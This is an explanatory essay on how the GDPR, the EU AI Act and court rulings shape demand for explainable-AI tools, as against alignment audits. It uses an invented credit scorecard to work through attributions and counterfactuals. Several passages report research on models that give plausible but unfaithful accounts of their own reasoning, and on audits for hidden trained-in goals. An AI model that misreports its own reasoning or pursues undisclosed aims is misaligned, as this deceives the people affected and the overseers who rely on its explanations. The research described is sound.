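# How legal explanation requirements shape demand for AI interpretability research

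## What a duty to explain asks for and what interpretability research studies

Banks, employers and public agencies use automated systems to decide who gets a loan, an interview or a benefit, and several laws require them to explain the results to the people affected. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to meaningful information about certain automated decisions, and the EU AI Act adds duties for uses such as credit scoring. The United States has no general right of this kind, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes, but its credit laws require lenders to give specific reasons when they turn someone down. Interpretability research, a field of computer science, studies how an AI model turns inputs into outputs, in some cases by examining the computation inside it.

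Whether explanation laws create demand for interpretability research in general depends on what needs explaining. A person whom a bank has turned down wants a decision explanation, which is an account, for the person affected, of why a system produced one particular outcome. A developer about to release a powerful model needs an alignment audit, which investigates what the model tends to pursue across all its behaviour, including any undisclosed aims. An explanation of why a model refused one loan, even a complete one, doesn't show the applicant how the same model behaves when nobody checks its work.

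*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) sorts explanation techniques into local methods, which deal with a single output, and global methods, which describe a model's overall behaviour. This distinction is close to, but not the same as, the one between a decision explanation and an alignment audit. For example, a chart of how income affects approval across all applicants is global, but it would not reveal an aim that appears only in circumstances absent from the data.

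### An invented scorecard

A small example will help with the calculations here and later. The scorecard below is an invention, and no lender uses it:

Score = 700 − 1 × card utilisation (%) + 8 × years of credit history − 10 × recent credit inquiries

Card utilisation is the share of a person's card limit that they have borrowed, and an inquiry is a lender's check of their credit file. The applicant, also invented, has 60% utilisation, 4 years of history and 3 inquiries, which gives 700 − 60 + 32 − 30 = 642. This is 18 points below the pass mark of 660, so the lender refuses the application.

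Anyone with the formula can redo this sum, and *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) holds that the best explanation of a model like this is the model itself. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin reserves "interpretable" for models that people can understand by design, and uses "explainable" for black boxes with an explanation added afterwards. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) adopts her distinction. An alignment audit would also have no unstated aim to find in the scorecard, because the formula fully describes its behaviour.

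However, even a model with as few as ten parameters is difficult to analyse, according to *Position* (Biecek and Samek, 2024), and models in real applications often have hundreds or thousands. The label "inherently interpretable" can also be wrong. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) treats it as a claim that needs checking and gives the example of attention, the mechanism by which a language model weights some words of its input more than others. Researchers first took those weights as a built-in explanation, but later work cast doubt on whether they reflect how the model reaches its answer.

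### Explaining a decision from the outside

When a model is too complicated to serve as its own explanation, developers usually turn to a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output. The most common kind is feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the credit or blame. In an additive model such as the scorecard, a feature's attribution is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and a chosen baseline value. Lundberg and Lee derive this formula for linear models whose inputs vary independently, with the average value as the baseline. Suppose the average applicant has 30% utilisation, 10 years of history and 1 inquiry, for a score of 740:

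| Feature | Weight | Applicant | Baseline | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card utilisation (%) | −1 | 60 | 30 | −30 |
| Years of history | +8 | 4 | 10 | −48 |
| Recent inquiries | −10 | 3 | 1 | −20 |

The attributions add up to −98, the gap between 642 and 740, and short credit history is the main reason for the refusal. If the baseline history is 5 years instead of 10, the attribution for history shrinks to −8 and card utilisation becomes the main reason, even though the model, the applicant and the arithmetic are the same. The model doesn't determine which baseline is right, so somebody has to choose.

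LIME and SHAP, the best-known attribution methods, extend the idea to models that are not additive. LIME generates variations on the applicant's data, runs the model on each one and fits a small linear formula to the results, giving more weight to variations closer to the real applicant. SHAP uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. It starts from the model's expected output for an unknown applicant, reveals the inputs one at a time and credits each with the resulting change in the output. When inputs interact, the credit each one gets depends on the order in which they are revealed, so SHAP averages over every possible order.

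Lundberg and Lee proved that only one additive attribution has three properties: the shares add up to the model's output, an absent input gets no share, and an input's share never falls when a change to the model makes that input count for more. Calculating the shares exactly takes a lot of computation because the number of input combinations doubles with each input and exceeds a million at twenty inputs. In practice, software samples the combinations instead, and Martens and colleagues warn that two runs on the same applicant can return different "important" features.

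A counterfactual explanation states how the inputs would have had to differ for the outcome to change. With 42% utilisation instead of 60%, the invented applicant would have scored 660 and passed. For complex models, a program searches for small input changes that flip the decision. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) point out in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* that the result depends heavily on how the program measures "small" and on which inputs it assumes can be changed. Several counterfactuals are usually true at once, so whoever gives the explanation can choose which to disclose. Martens and colleagues imagine a bank that tells a woman she would have got the loan with a higher income, ten more years in her job and a smaller loan amount. The bank does not tell her that the model would also have approved her if she had been a man.

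### Studying the computation inside

Attribution and counterfactual methods can work without examining a model's internal computation, but other research studies that computation directly. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic asked its model Claude for the capital of the state where Dallas is located. They found internal activity that represented Texas before the model produced "Austin". When they replaced the Texas representation with one for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento".

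That replacement step makes the finding credible. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, stress that the test is separate from the explanation, so the swap would probably have failed if the researchers had been wrong about what the activity represented. The evidence still has a limit, because the researchers identified the Texas activity with the help of a substitute model that imitates the original, though they observed the effect in the original's own answer. The work is also slow. Anthropic reported in 2025 that understanding the computation behind a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort, and that the method captured only a fraction of that computation.

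The Dallas trace explains one output, so the same technique could in principle help explain a lender's decision if the lender used a language model to make it. The laboratories mostly do interpretability research for other purposes. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's team now concentrates on monitoring for misalignment that a model does not put into words, and on tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith and colleagues (2025) announced that their team at Google DeepMind had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more direct work on safety problems. In a small-scale alignment audit, researchers at Anthropic have also examined a model's internals to look for a goal that they had deliberately trained into it.

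### When a convincing explanation is false

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what actually produced the output. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Suppose the lender with the invented scorecard writes to the applicant that it turned them down because they had not been in their current job long enough. The letter is plausible, since many lenders care about job tenure. But job tenure is not in the formula, so the letter is false, and an applicant who has never seen the formula cannot tell.

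Asking readers which explanations they find good therefore does not measure faithfulness, and neither does checking whether explanations help people perform better. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the second point with a hypothetical system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust the model when punctuation is highlighted and make better decisions, although every highlight misdescribes how the model works. Because any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, Jacovi and Goldberg want faithfulness measured by degree rather than judged as all or nothing.

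Language models make the problem worse because they write fluent reasons on request. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of carrying the one. But inside the model, they found one path that estimated the rough size of the sum and another that worked out the last digit. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues more generally that producing a plausible rationale is a real ability, but a different one from identifying what drove a decision.

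Such accounts have some value. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) had 18 models make yes-or-no judgements, such as whether an employee would leave or a patient had heart disease, and explain each one. Other models then predicted each model's answer on a similar case, with and without the explanation. Seeing the explanation closed 11% to 37% of the gap between prediction without it and perfect prediction. The models' own explanations also helped more than explanations from different models that had given the same answer, which suggests that they carry some information about the model's own workings.

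But between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men rather than swerve and kill four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the sexes were swapped. The tests gave the models no particular reason to mislead, and the researchers leave open whether the results would hold for a model that had one.

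Explanations of a model's internals can go wrong in the same way. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that describes a model's internal state in English, and a second component that tries to rebuild the state from the description. Training rewards descriptions that let the second component rebuild the state accurately. Šekrst and Geld object that a description can be enough to identify a state and still be wrong about what the state does. The objection seems right about the training, which the tool's developers acknowledge does not directly reward faithfulness. They also checked their case studies with independent methods.

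A faithful explanation can still leave a person without recourse, the steps they can take to get a better decision next time. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family that applies for public housing with assets above the limit and a suitable home of its own, each of which bars admission under the US rules. A language model correctly explained that the assets were too high, but a family that fixed only the assets and reapplied would be refused again because of the home. The paper tested seven rule systems from software access control and US benefits. In six of them, when a refusal had several sufficient reasons, the person could almost never succeed by fixing just one. The invented scorecard avoids this problem because points add up, so 18 more from any source are enough.

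### The claim under test

The following cases test the claim that compliance creates more demand for justifications written for users than for alignment audits. A lender that must send a reason to every refused applicant needs many short, readable reasons and will pay for tools that supply them. To write these letters, it does not need to know what the model would do in a very different situation.

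Biecek and Samek come closest to making the claim in print. They divide explainable AI into work for lay users, partly motivated by legal requirements, and work for developers and auditors who want to examine a model and find its faults. They find that the user-oriented perspective dominates the highly cited review papers from 2023, and argue that the other is under-explored. This is suggestive, but a reading of review papers cannot show that the law caused the imbalance, and the second category includes much ordinary debugging as well as alignment audits. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) adds that existing legal requirements mostly concern systems and decisions, not a readable record of an AI agent's internal reasoning.

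Sovrano and colleagues, however, read the EU AI Act's explanation duties as all requiring faithfulness, and some as covering a model's global behaviour. If regulators enforce that reading, a pleasant but false letter will not satisfy the duties, and lenders will need research that can tell true explanations from false ones. They might still not need alignment audits, because a faithful account of how a credit model weighs its inputs might satisfy the whole duty. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, would have EU law require a legal justification as well as the technical explanation, which would probably shift effort further towards the person affected. Even if compliance money goes mainly to user-facing work, alignment audits may have other funders, so the claim concerns the direction of legal demand and not the total amount of research.

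Four questions make the cases comparable:

1. Who receives the explanation?
2. What is it about?
3. Who can check that it is true?
4. What follows if it is false?

In the invented example, the explanation goes to one applicant and concerns one score, 642. Only someone with the formula and the credit file can check the letter. The applicant's satisfaction with it doesn't show that it is accurate. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) cites a growing number of studies in which the trust that explanations created had no correlation with how well the AI performed. If the letter wrongly gives job tenure as a reason, the applicant may stay in a job needlessly. They may also miss a chance at contestation, which means challenging a decision as wrong and seeking to have it reversed. If two of the three inquiries on file belong to somebody else, the correct score is 662, which is a pass, but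 an applicant who isn't told that inquiries affected the score has no reason to check them.

In an alignment audit, the explanation usually goes to the developer or an outside evaluator, and it covers the model's general behaviour, including in situations that have not yet come up. Checking it requires access to the model, and often to its internals. If the audit wrongly clears the model, the developer may release it with an undetected aim, which can harm people who never applied for a decision.

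## The GDPR and a refused phone contract in Vienna

A mobile phone operator refused a customer, identified in court papers as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment had rated her as not creditworthy. A credit agency now named Dun & Bradstreet Austria had carried out the assessment, and the dispute over what it had to tell her reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court. The court's judgment of 27 February 2025, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), sets out what the GDPR requires a company to tell someone about an automated decision.

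CK first complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic of its assessment. The agency challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy protected anything it had not already told her. So far it had given her a score and a statement that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court held that she could not tell from this how the agency had arrived at its prediction about her. The decision became final, but the agency gave her nothing more. When CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce it, the city refused, saying the agency had already done enough, so she sued in Vienna's Administrative Court.

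The Vienna court saw clear signs that the explanation was false as well as vague. According to the information CK had received, her credit standing was very good, yet the assessment behind the refusal had rated her a bad risk even for €10 a month. The court appointed an expert to work out what the agency should disclose, and in 2022 it asked the CJEU how much information counts as "meaningful", whether CK had to receive enough to challenge the decision effectively, and whether she had to be able to check that the information was true. It also asked what should happen when an answer contains trade secrets or other people's data, and whether Austria could keep a law that, as a rule, denied access when it would reveal a trade secret.

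### The articles behind the right

The rules are spread over several articles of the GDPR and one of its recitals. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret an EU law but are not binding on their own.

| Provision | When it applies | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | A company collects data from the person | Notice of automated decision-making, with "meaningful information about the logic involved" |
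| Article 14 | A company gets the data from another source | The same notice |
| Article 15 | The person asks for access | The same information, plus a copy of their personal data |
| Article 22 | A decision rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects | A right not to be subject to the decision, with exceptions |
| Recital 71 | A court interprets the articles | A list of safeguards that includes an explanation of the decision |

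Article 22 allows a fully automated decision if it is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. This list does not include an explanation, which only Recital 71 mentions, and the omission later became the centre of a long academic dispute.

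A company must describe the logic "at least" for decisions of the kind Article 22 covers. If its staff actually assess each case themselves, it may therefore have to explain much less to the applicant.

Credit scoring did not fit easily into this scheme, because the agency calculates the score but somebody else refuses the contract. The CJEU addressed this in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21). A lender had turned a person down after receiving a poor SCHUFA score, and SCHUFA would describe its method only in general terms. It argued that the lender had made the decision. If the court had agreed, SCHUFA would have owed no explanation, and the lender would have owed one without having the information to give it. The court held instead that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when the recipient "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether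 to enter into a contract.

The court had paused CK's case to wait for this ruling, which placed the duty to explain on the company that knows the formula. That duty would probably not cover a score that plays only a small part in a lender's decision.

### The dispute over whether the right existed

Scholars were arguing about these provisions before the GDPR took effect in May 2018. In a 2016 paper on EU rules for algorithmic decisions, Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that the GDPR would effectively create a "right to explanation". They thought an adequate explanation would at least show how a model's inputs relate to its predictions, such as which inputs matter most, or whether belonging to a minority makes a loan less likely. They also presented the law as an opportunity for computer scientists to design algorithms that allow explanation, an early form of the expectation that a legal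 duty would create demand for technical research.

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in a 2017 paper that the right does not exist in the GDPR. They pointed out that the binding safeguards listed in Article 22 do not include an explanation, and that legislators had dropped this safeguard from an earlier draft, which suggested that the omission was deliberate.

Their second argument was about timing. A company sends the notices under Articles 13 and 14 when it obtains the data, usually before it has decided anything, so those notices can describe only how the system works in general. Article 15 uses the same words, including "envisaged consequences", which refers to the future. Wachter and her colleagues concluded that Article 15 also entitles people only to a general description of the system, even if they ask after a refusal.

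Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles disagreed the same year, arguing that "meaningful" information must be information a person can use to exercise their rights, and that this amounts to a right to explanation regardless of the recital's status.

The CJEU's reasoning is close to theirs. It placed the right in Article 15 and interpreted that article by its purpose, which for automated decisions is mainly to let people express their view and contest the result. People cannot do this properly without understanding the reasons for the decision. The CJEU cited Recital 71 in support and held that Article 15 gives "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and the result it produced. The judges agreed that Articles 13, 14 and 15 belong together, but they did not infer that a person who asks after a decision is entitled only to what the company could have said before it.

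This settles whether the right exists for decisions under Article 22, but not how detailed an explanation must be or what people can demand when a human has played some part in the decision.

### What the agency had to explain

Under the ruling, CK can require an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her personal data to produce the result. The CJEU arrived at this wording partly by comparing translations of the GDPR. The English text refers to the "logic" of a decision, while the Czech version uses a word for procedure and the Polish version a word for principles. The court treated these versions as complementary. It did the same with "meaningful", which is closer to "useful" in Dutch, "relevant" in Romanian and "important" in Spanish.

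For the invented scorecard in the previous section, the procedure would be adding up the points and comparing the total with the pass mark of 660. The principles would include the rule that recent credit inquiries count against an applicant. The words "actually applied" matter most for interpretability research because they bring the legal standard close to faithfulness. The letter that falsely gave job tenure as the reason would not meet that standard.

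The Vienna court had asked whether the explanation must contain a long list of items, including the source of each parameter and its influence on the score. The CJEU did not adopt the list. It held that neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step in the computation is enough. The GDPR requires information to be concise and easy to understand, and most people could not use either to contest a decision. But a company cannot refuse to explain a system on the ground that it is too complicated. These two requirements are hard to meet together when the model is large, and the court did not specify how much a company may omit before the explanation is no longer true.

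For profiling like CK's, the CJEU suggested a way to meet the standard. The Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, a form that researchers had already proposed with the GDPR in mind. The lender with the invented scorecard could write:

> We used your card utilisation, the length of your credit history and the number of recent inquiries. You scored 642 and needed 660. You would have passed with utilisation of 42% instead of 60%, or with one recent inquiry instead of three.

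This letter would be accurate and would show the applicant which data to check. It would not include the weight of every input or the reasons for the pass mark. The CJEU suggested this approach as one the national court could accept, so other courts can still ask for more.

The judges also addressed the mismatch between the good score the agency had shown CK and the phone operator's refusal to give her a contract. If the agency sent the operator a profile that it never gave CK, her right of access covers that profile. The agency must also explain how it reached the actual result and why that result differed from the one it had shown her.

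### Trade secrets and the role of the court

The agency's main defence had been secrecy, and Austrian law supported it by generally excluding access that would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion, because the competing interests must be weighed case by case and a member state cannot decide the outcome in advance.

A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must now give the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on each side and decides how much the person may see. Secrecy can limit the answer, but the person should not be refused all information. Companies also have some protection, because staff of data protection authorities have a duty of professional secrecy.

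How much detail people get in practice depends on these national bodies. *The Right to an Explanation in Practice*, by Ljubiša Metikoš and Jef Ausloos, examines cases before courts and data protection authorities across the EU. The cases raised questions about which decisions the right covers, what an explanation must contain and how to balance the right against other interests. Metikoš and Ausloos argue that the right to an explanation in the EU AI Act leaves many of these questions unanswered.

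In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court ordered the ride-hailing company Ola to tell drivers the main criteria behind automated deductions from their earnings, and the role those criteria had played. That order, like the later CJEU ruling, focused on the criteria a person needs in order to object. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that Uber could not rely on human review to avoid explaining its decisions to block drivers it suspected of fraud, because the review was little more than symbolic.

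### The attempt to loosen Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. It would have replaced the right not to be subject to an automated decision with a statement of when companies may make one. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, objected that this would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions.

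The proposal also changed the exception for contracts, so that an automated decision could count as necessary even if a human could have made it. Under the current text, someone in CK's position could argue that full automation was unnecessary because an employee could easily have reviewed a €10 contract. The Commission's wording would have removed that argument.

The amendment then went to the Council of the EU, where member states' governments negotiate legislation. The Council's first draft, the *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dropped it in February, as EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* reports. EDRi welcomed this and recommended against reopening the issue.

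By May the amendment was back in a later draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), which rewrote Article 22 but kept the "right not to be subject" to automated decisions. According to Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, the clarification about contracts had moved out of the article and into a recital. Barczentewicz, who favours looser rules, considers the clarification the Commission's most useful change to Article 22 and regrets the move. The draft also asked the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national authorities, to specify criteria for decisions under Article 22. That guidance could matter more to companies than the wording of the article.

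A less prominent amendment concerns access requests, which people like CK use to obtain an explanation. The Commission wanted to let companies refuse requests that abuse the right for purposes other than protecting personal data. The Council of the EU's May draft was narrower and required the company to show that the person making the request had an abusive intention. Even so, a company that doesn't want to explain a decision would gain a new argument for refusing.

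The Council of the EU announced its negotiating position on 21 October, after several more months of drafting (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks on a final text can start only once the European Parliament also has a position (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Parliament still had none on 25 October (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026). In March, EU leaders had called for agreement on all such packages before the end of 2026 (Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026). The existing Article 22 applies until a change adopted by Parliament and the Council takes effect.

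The amendments would affect interpretability research mainly by changing how many explanations companies owe. Looser rules on contracts would probably lead to more fully automated decisions, each of which companies would have to explain. That would increase demand for short letters to applicants, but would not require the letters to explain decisions in more depth.

### Can anyone check the explanation?

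The Vienna court's expert thought CK needed enough information to recalculate her score. At a minimum, the agency would have to give her:

- the personal data it used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value it assigned to her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value, such as an age band

The expert also wanted her to have a list of the scores that the same formula had produced in the six months before and after hers. This may seem excessive, but one person's score is weak evidence that a formula is the real one. Suppose the lender with the invented scorecard disclosed a false version:

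Score = 760 − 2 × card utilisation (%) + 8 × years of credit history − 10 × recent credit inquiries

The refused applicant, with 60% utilisation, 4 years of history and 3 inquiries, would recalculate their score and find nothing wrong. The error shows up only when somebody tries the formula on another person, such as the average applicant with 30% utilisation, 10 years of history and 1 inquiry:

| Applicant | Real formula | False formula |
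|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 642 | 642 |
| Average applicant | 740 | 770 |

The difference also matters to the refused applicant. They could pass under the false formula by cutting their utilisation to 51%, but their real score would then be 651 and the lender would refuse them again. Finding the error requires other people's data and scores, and the GDPR protects those people's data too.

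The Vienna court therefore asked whether an explanation must be full enough for the recipient to establish that the decision was really based on it. Otherwise, the court warned, any company could give incorrect information and the right would be useless. The CJEU did not require this. It considered the question together with those about the explanation's content, repeated that the explanation must describe what the company actually did, and noted that CK has a separate right to check that her personal data are correct. The law therefore requires a true explanation but doesn't guarantee the recipient the means to verify it.

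The trade secret procedure partly makes up for this. Once a court has the real formula, a judge or an appointed expert can compare it with what the company told the applicant. Data protection authorities can also demand any information they need for an investigation. Under the GDPR, a company that violates an applicant's rights by lying to them can face compensation claims and fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

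However, the procedure decides how much the person may see, and it starts when a company claims secrecy. A company that sends a false letter and claims no secrecy has no reason to hand anything over unless the recipient complains. Accuracy is enforceable under the GDPR, but enforcement depends on someone noticing a problem and having the patience to pursue it. CK had an obvious reason to complain, because the agency had described her as a good risk after the phone operator had refused her as a bad one. An applicant whose letter says they haven't been in their job long enough has no such clue. Even in CK's case, the city accepted the agency's inadequate answer, and she was still in court more than five years after winning a final decision.

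The checking that does happen requires little research into a model's internal computation. An expert can check a points-based score by redoing the sum, and can test a counterfactual statement about a complex model by changing the relevant input and running the model again. It is harder to show that a short description of a neural network's "procedure and principles" is faithful, and a regulator that required companies to show this could create demand for better methods. But a company can avoid the difficulty by using a model simple enough to explain, and SCHUFA has since announced a simpler score.

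CK is entitled to know what the agency did with her personal data to produce one credit profile. The explanation goes to her or, where there are secrets, to a court or authority first. An alignment audit would not help the agency answer her, because her right to an explanation does not require it to find out how its model would behave in situations that have not come up. A data protection authority could use its general powers to look further into the system, for instance if it suspected discrimination.

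## Counterfactual explanations, a research line built to fit the GDPR

Two of the scholars who denied that the GDPR contains a right to explanation also designed an explanation that companies could give voluntarily. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) listed four obstacles to making companies reveal how their models work: no binding right existed, such a right would cover only some fully automated decisions, complex models are hard to explain, and companies want to protect their trade secrets. They proposed telling people which facts about them would have produced a different result, without explaining how the model works internally. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that it refused the loan because their income was £30,000 and would have granted it at £45,000.

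They chose this form by asking what an affected person might want to do with an explanation: understand the decision, contest it, or get a better result next time. They argued that none of these aims requires explaining the model's internal logic. A short if-then statement also fits the GDPR's requirement for concise, plain information, and it reveals little about the algorithm and no one else's data.

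The GDPR therefore influenced the design of counterfactual explanations, even though their designers believed the law did not require anyone to use them. They wanted companies to go beyond the law by explaining every automated decision on request, including favourable decisions and those in which a human took part. When the CJEU recognised a right to explanation in 2025, it suggested much the same kind of explanation.

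### Finding the nearest approval

Developers usually train a model by holding the data fixed and adjusting the model's weights until its errors are small. Wachter and colleagues reverse this. Their program holds the model fixed and adjusts one person's data until the output changes, looking for the data x′ that make the following sum as small as possible:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

| Term | Meaning | For the invented applicant |
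|---|---|---|
| x | The person's real data | 60% utilisation, 4 years of history, 3 inquiries |
| x′ | The changed data | What the program is looking for |
| f(x′) | The model's output for the changed data | The new score |
| y′ | The desired output | 660, the pass mark |
| d(x, x′) | The distance between the real and the changed data | Depends on how the lender measures it |
| λ | The importance of reaching the target compared with staying close | Increases during the search |

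The squared term penalizes missing the target. For the applicant's real data it is (642 − 660)² = 324, and it falls to zero at a score of 660. The distance starts at zero for the real data and grows with every change. If λ is small, the program may return a compromise, such as a score of 655, which would still lead to a refusal. The program therefore increases λ and searches again until the score is close enough to the target.

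The applicant needs 18 more points. Cutting card utilisation from 60% to 42% or increasing credit history from 4 to 6.25 years would add exactly that. Going from three recent inquiries to one would add 20 points, slightly more than necessary, because inquiries come in whole numbers. If the lender treats any passing score as on target, the choice among these changes depends entirely on the distance.

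The simplest distance uses raw numbers, so one percentage point of utilisation counts as much as one year of history. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the input's median absolute deviation, which measures how far people typically are from the median. A change then counts as small if people often differ by that much. Suppose that at lender A this deviation is 20 percentage points for utilisation, 3 years for history and 1 for inquiries. Lender B uses the same scorecard, but the deviation for utilisation among its applicants is 30 points.

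| Single change that leads to approval | Distance in raw numbers | Distance at lender A | Distance at lender B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation from 60% to 42% | 18 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| History from 4 to 6.25 years | 2.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Inquiries from 3 to 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The program reports the change with the smallest distance. The scorecard and the applicant are the same throughout, but the reported change is to inquiries when distance is measured in raw numbers, to credit history at lender A and to utilisation at lender B. This matters to the applicant, who may be able to pay off card debt within months but would have to wait more than two years for the longer credit history.

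Wachter and colleagues met the same problem with a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. They looked for changes that would have given each student an average prediction. For a student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, using an unscaled squared distance produced a grade average of 8.4, far above any real one, and an exam score of 20.6. Using the distance they recommend kept the grade average at 2.7 and raised the exam score to 34.9.

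For both Black students among the five examples, the final counterfactual also changed their race to white, which showed that the prediction depended on race. An explanation that leaves race out does not show that race had no effect, because the counterfactuals for the white students never mentioned race even though the same network used it for them too.

### The case for counterfactuals

The search is easy to run because it needs only standard optimisation tools. Security researchers were already running very similar searches to find tiny changes to an image that make a classifier mislabel it. Applicants don't need to understand the model to use the result. Wachter and colleagues point out that the neural networks of 2017 could have more than ten million parameters, while human working memory holds about seven items. They warned that a rule requiring companies to convey a model's internal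 logic to the public could prohibit many standard methods.

A counterfactual also helps people act, for example by showing whether a pay rise would make it worth reapplying. It can also help them challenge a decision. The GDPR lets people correct inaccurate data, but a company may hold tens of thousands of items about one person, and someone who learns that income mattered knows which record to check. Each counterfactual discloses only a few facts about the model, so it is less likely to expose a trade secret than a full description, provided the company can limit how many it gives.

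Another advantage is accuracy, because a counterfactual reports what the model itself does with different data, whereas LIME describes a simplified substitute for the model. *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* (Verma, Dickerson and Hines, 2020) lists this as a strength but notes that a counterfactual doesn't explicitly tell people why the model reached its decision. A counterfactual is true, but it covers only one alternative and leaves out most of how the model works.

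Wachter and colleagues accepted that this was a minimal explanation. They recommended statistical analysis for detecting bias and wanted broader interpretability research to continue. But counterfactual explanations appeal to companies with a legal duty to explain in large part because a company can give them to applicants without doing that research.

### From one formula to sixty methods

The proposal became a starting point for research on how to offer people recourse. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) lists 60 methods by date. Of these, 4 are older than the 2017 proposal, 6 are from 2018, 22 from 2019 and 26 from the first eleven months of 2020. *Endogenous Macrodynamics in Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) describes the 2017 framework as the baseline for many later methods.

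The GDPR accounts for only part of this growth. The idea of changing inputs until a decision flips is older. Wachter and colleagues cite David Martens and Foster Provost, who removed words from web pages until a classifier stopped labelling them as adult content. Still, later researchers used the law to justify their work. Karimi and colleagues mention the argument that the GDPR makes explanations and recommendations a legal necessity. Verma and colleagues list compliance with such laws as a benefit of explanations, and think the connection to legal doctrine makes counterfactuals appealing in finance and healthcare.

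Many of the new methods add conditions to the original formula. Verma and colleagues, who reviewed 39 papers, describe methods that consider only changes a person can make, because no one can act on advice to become ten years younger. Other methods penalise changes to many inputs at once, or combinations of values unlike any in the training data. Some also account for causal links between inputs, such as the fact that a person who earns another degree will be older by the time they finish it.

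Karimi and colleagues use these causal links to separate explanations from recommendations. A lender can explain a refusal if it knows which data its model would have accepted, but to recommend an action it also needs to know what else the action will change. Suppose the invented applicant tries to lower their utilisation by applying for a second card, and the card company checks their credit file. The extra inquiry lowers their score by 10 points, so utilisation has to fall to 32% instead of 42%. Karimi and colleagues found that the vast majority of methods produced only explanations, which are easier to produce because they require fewer assumptions about the world.

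Advice can also fail because the lender changes its model before the applicant returns. Wachter and colleagues suggested that companies could promise by contract to approve anyone who met the stated conditions within a set period. According to *Endogenous Macrodynamics in Algorithmic Recourse*, most research instead assumed that the model stays the same. Later work on this kind of failure has its own survey, *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (2024).

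### Advice with a stated range

A true counterfactual can mislead even if the model never changes. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a 32-year-old woman with an income of $50,000 and a current account balance of $4,000. The bank refuses her a loan and suggests increasing the balance to $14,000. She plans to raise her income to $55,000, save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34.

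By then her age and income will have changed too, but the bank's statement covered only her balance. She is assuming that those changes won't hurt her application, and that saving more than $14,000 won't either. These assumptions are reasonable for a simple model. A more complicated one might approve only applicants within a narrow range of ages, incomes and balances, and she can't tell which kind the bank uses.

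Günther and colleagues prove a general version of this problem. If a model could be any continuous function, its output at one counterfactual point provides no information about its output for other people, because a continuous function can pass through that point and still take any values at any finite number of other points. The counterfactual becomes informative once the company also specifies a region where the result is certain to hold.

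An explanation card describes such a region in ordinary language. In the main example, a decision tree trained on German credit data refuses an applicant who has no savings. The card advises the applicant to open a savings account and build it up to 100 German marks. It adds that any larger amount will also work, as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account. Housing and other credits make no difference, but a new job or another dependant might. The card also states that similar applicants under 26.5 years old receive the same refusal and advice.

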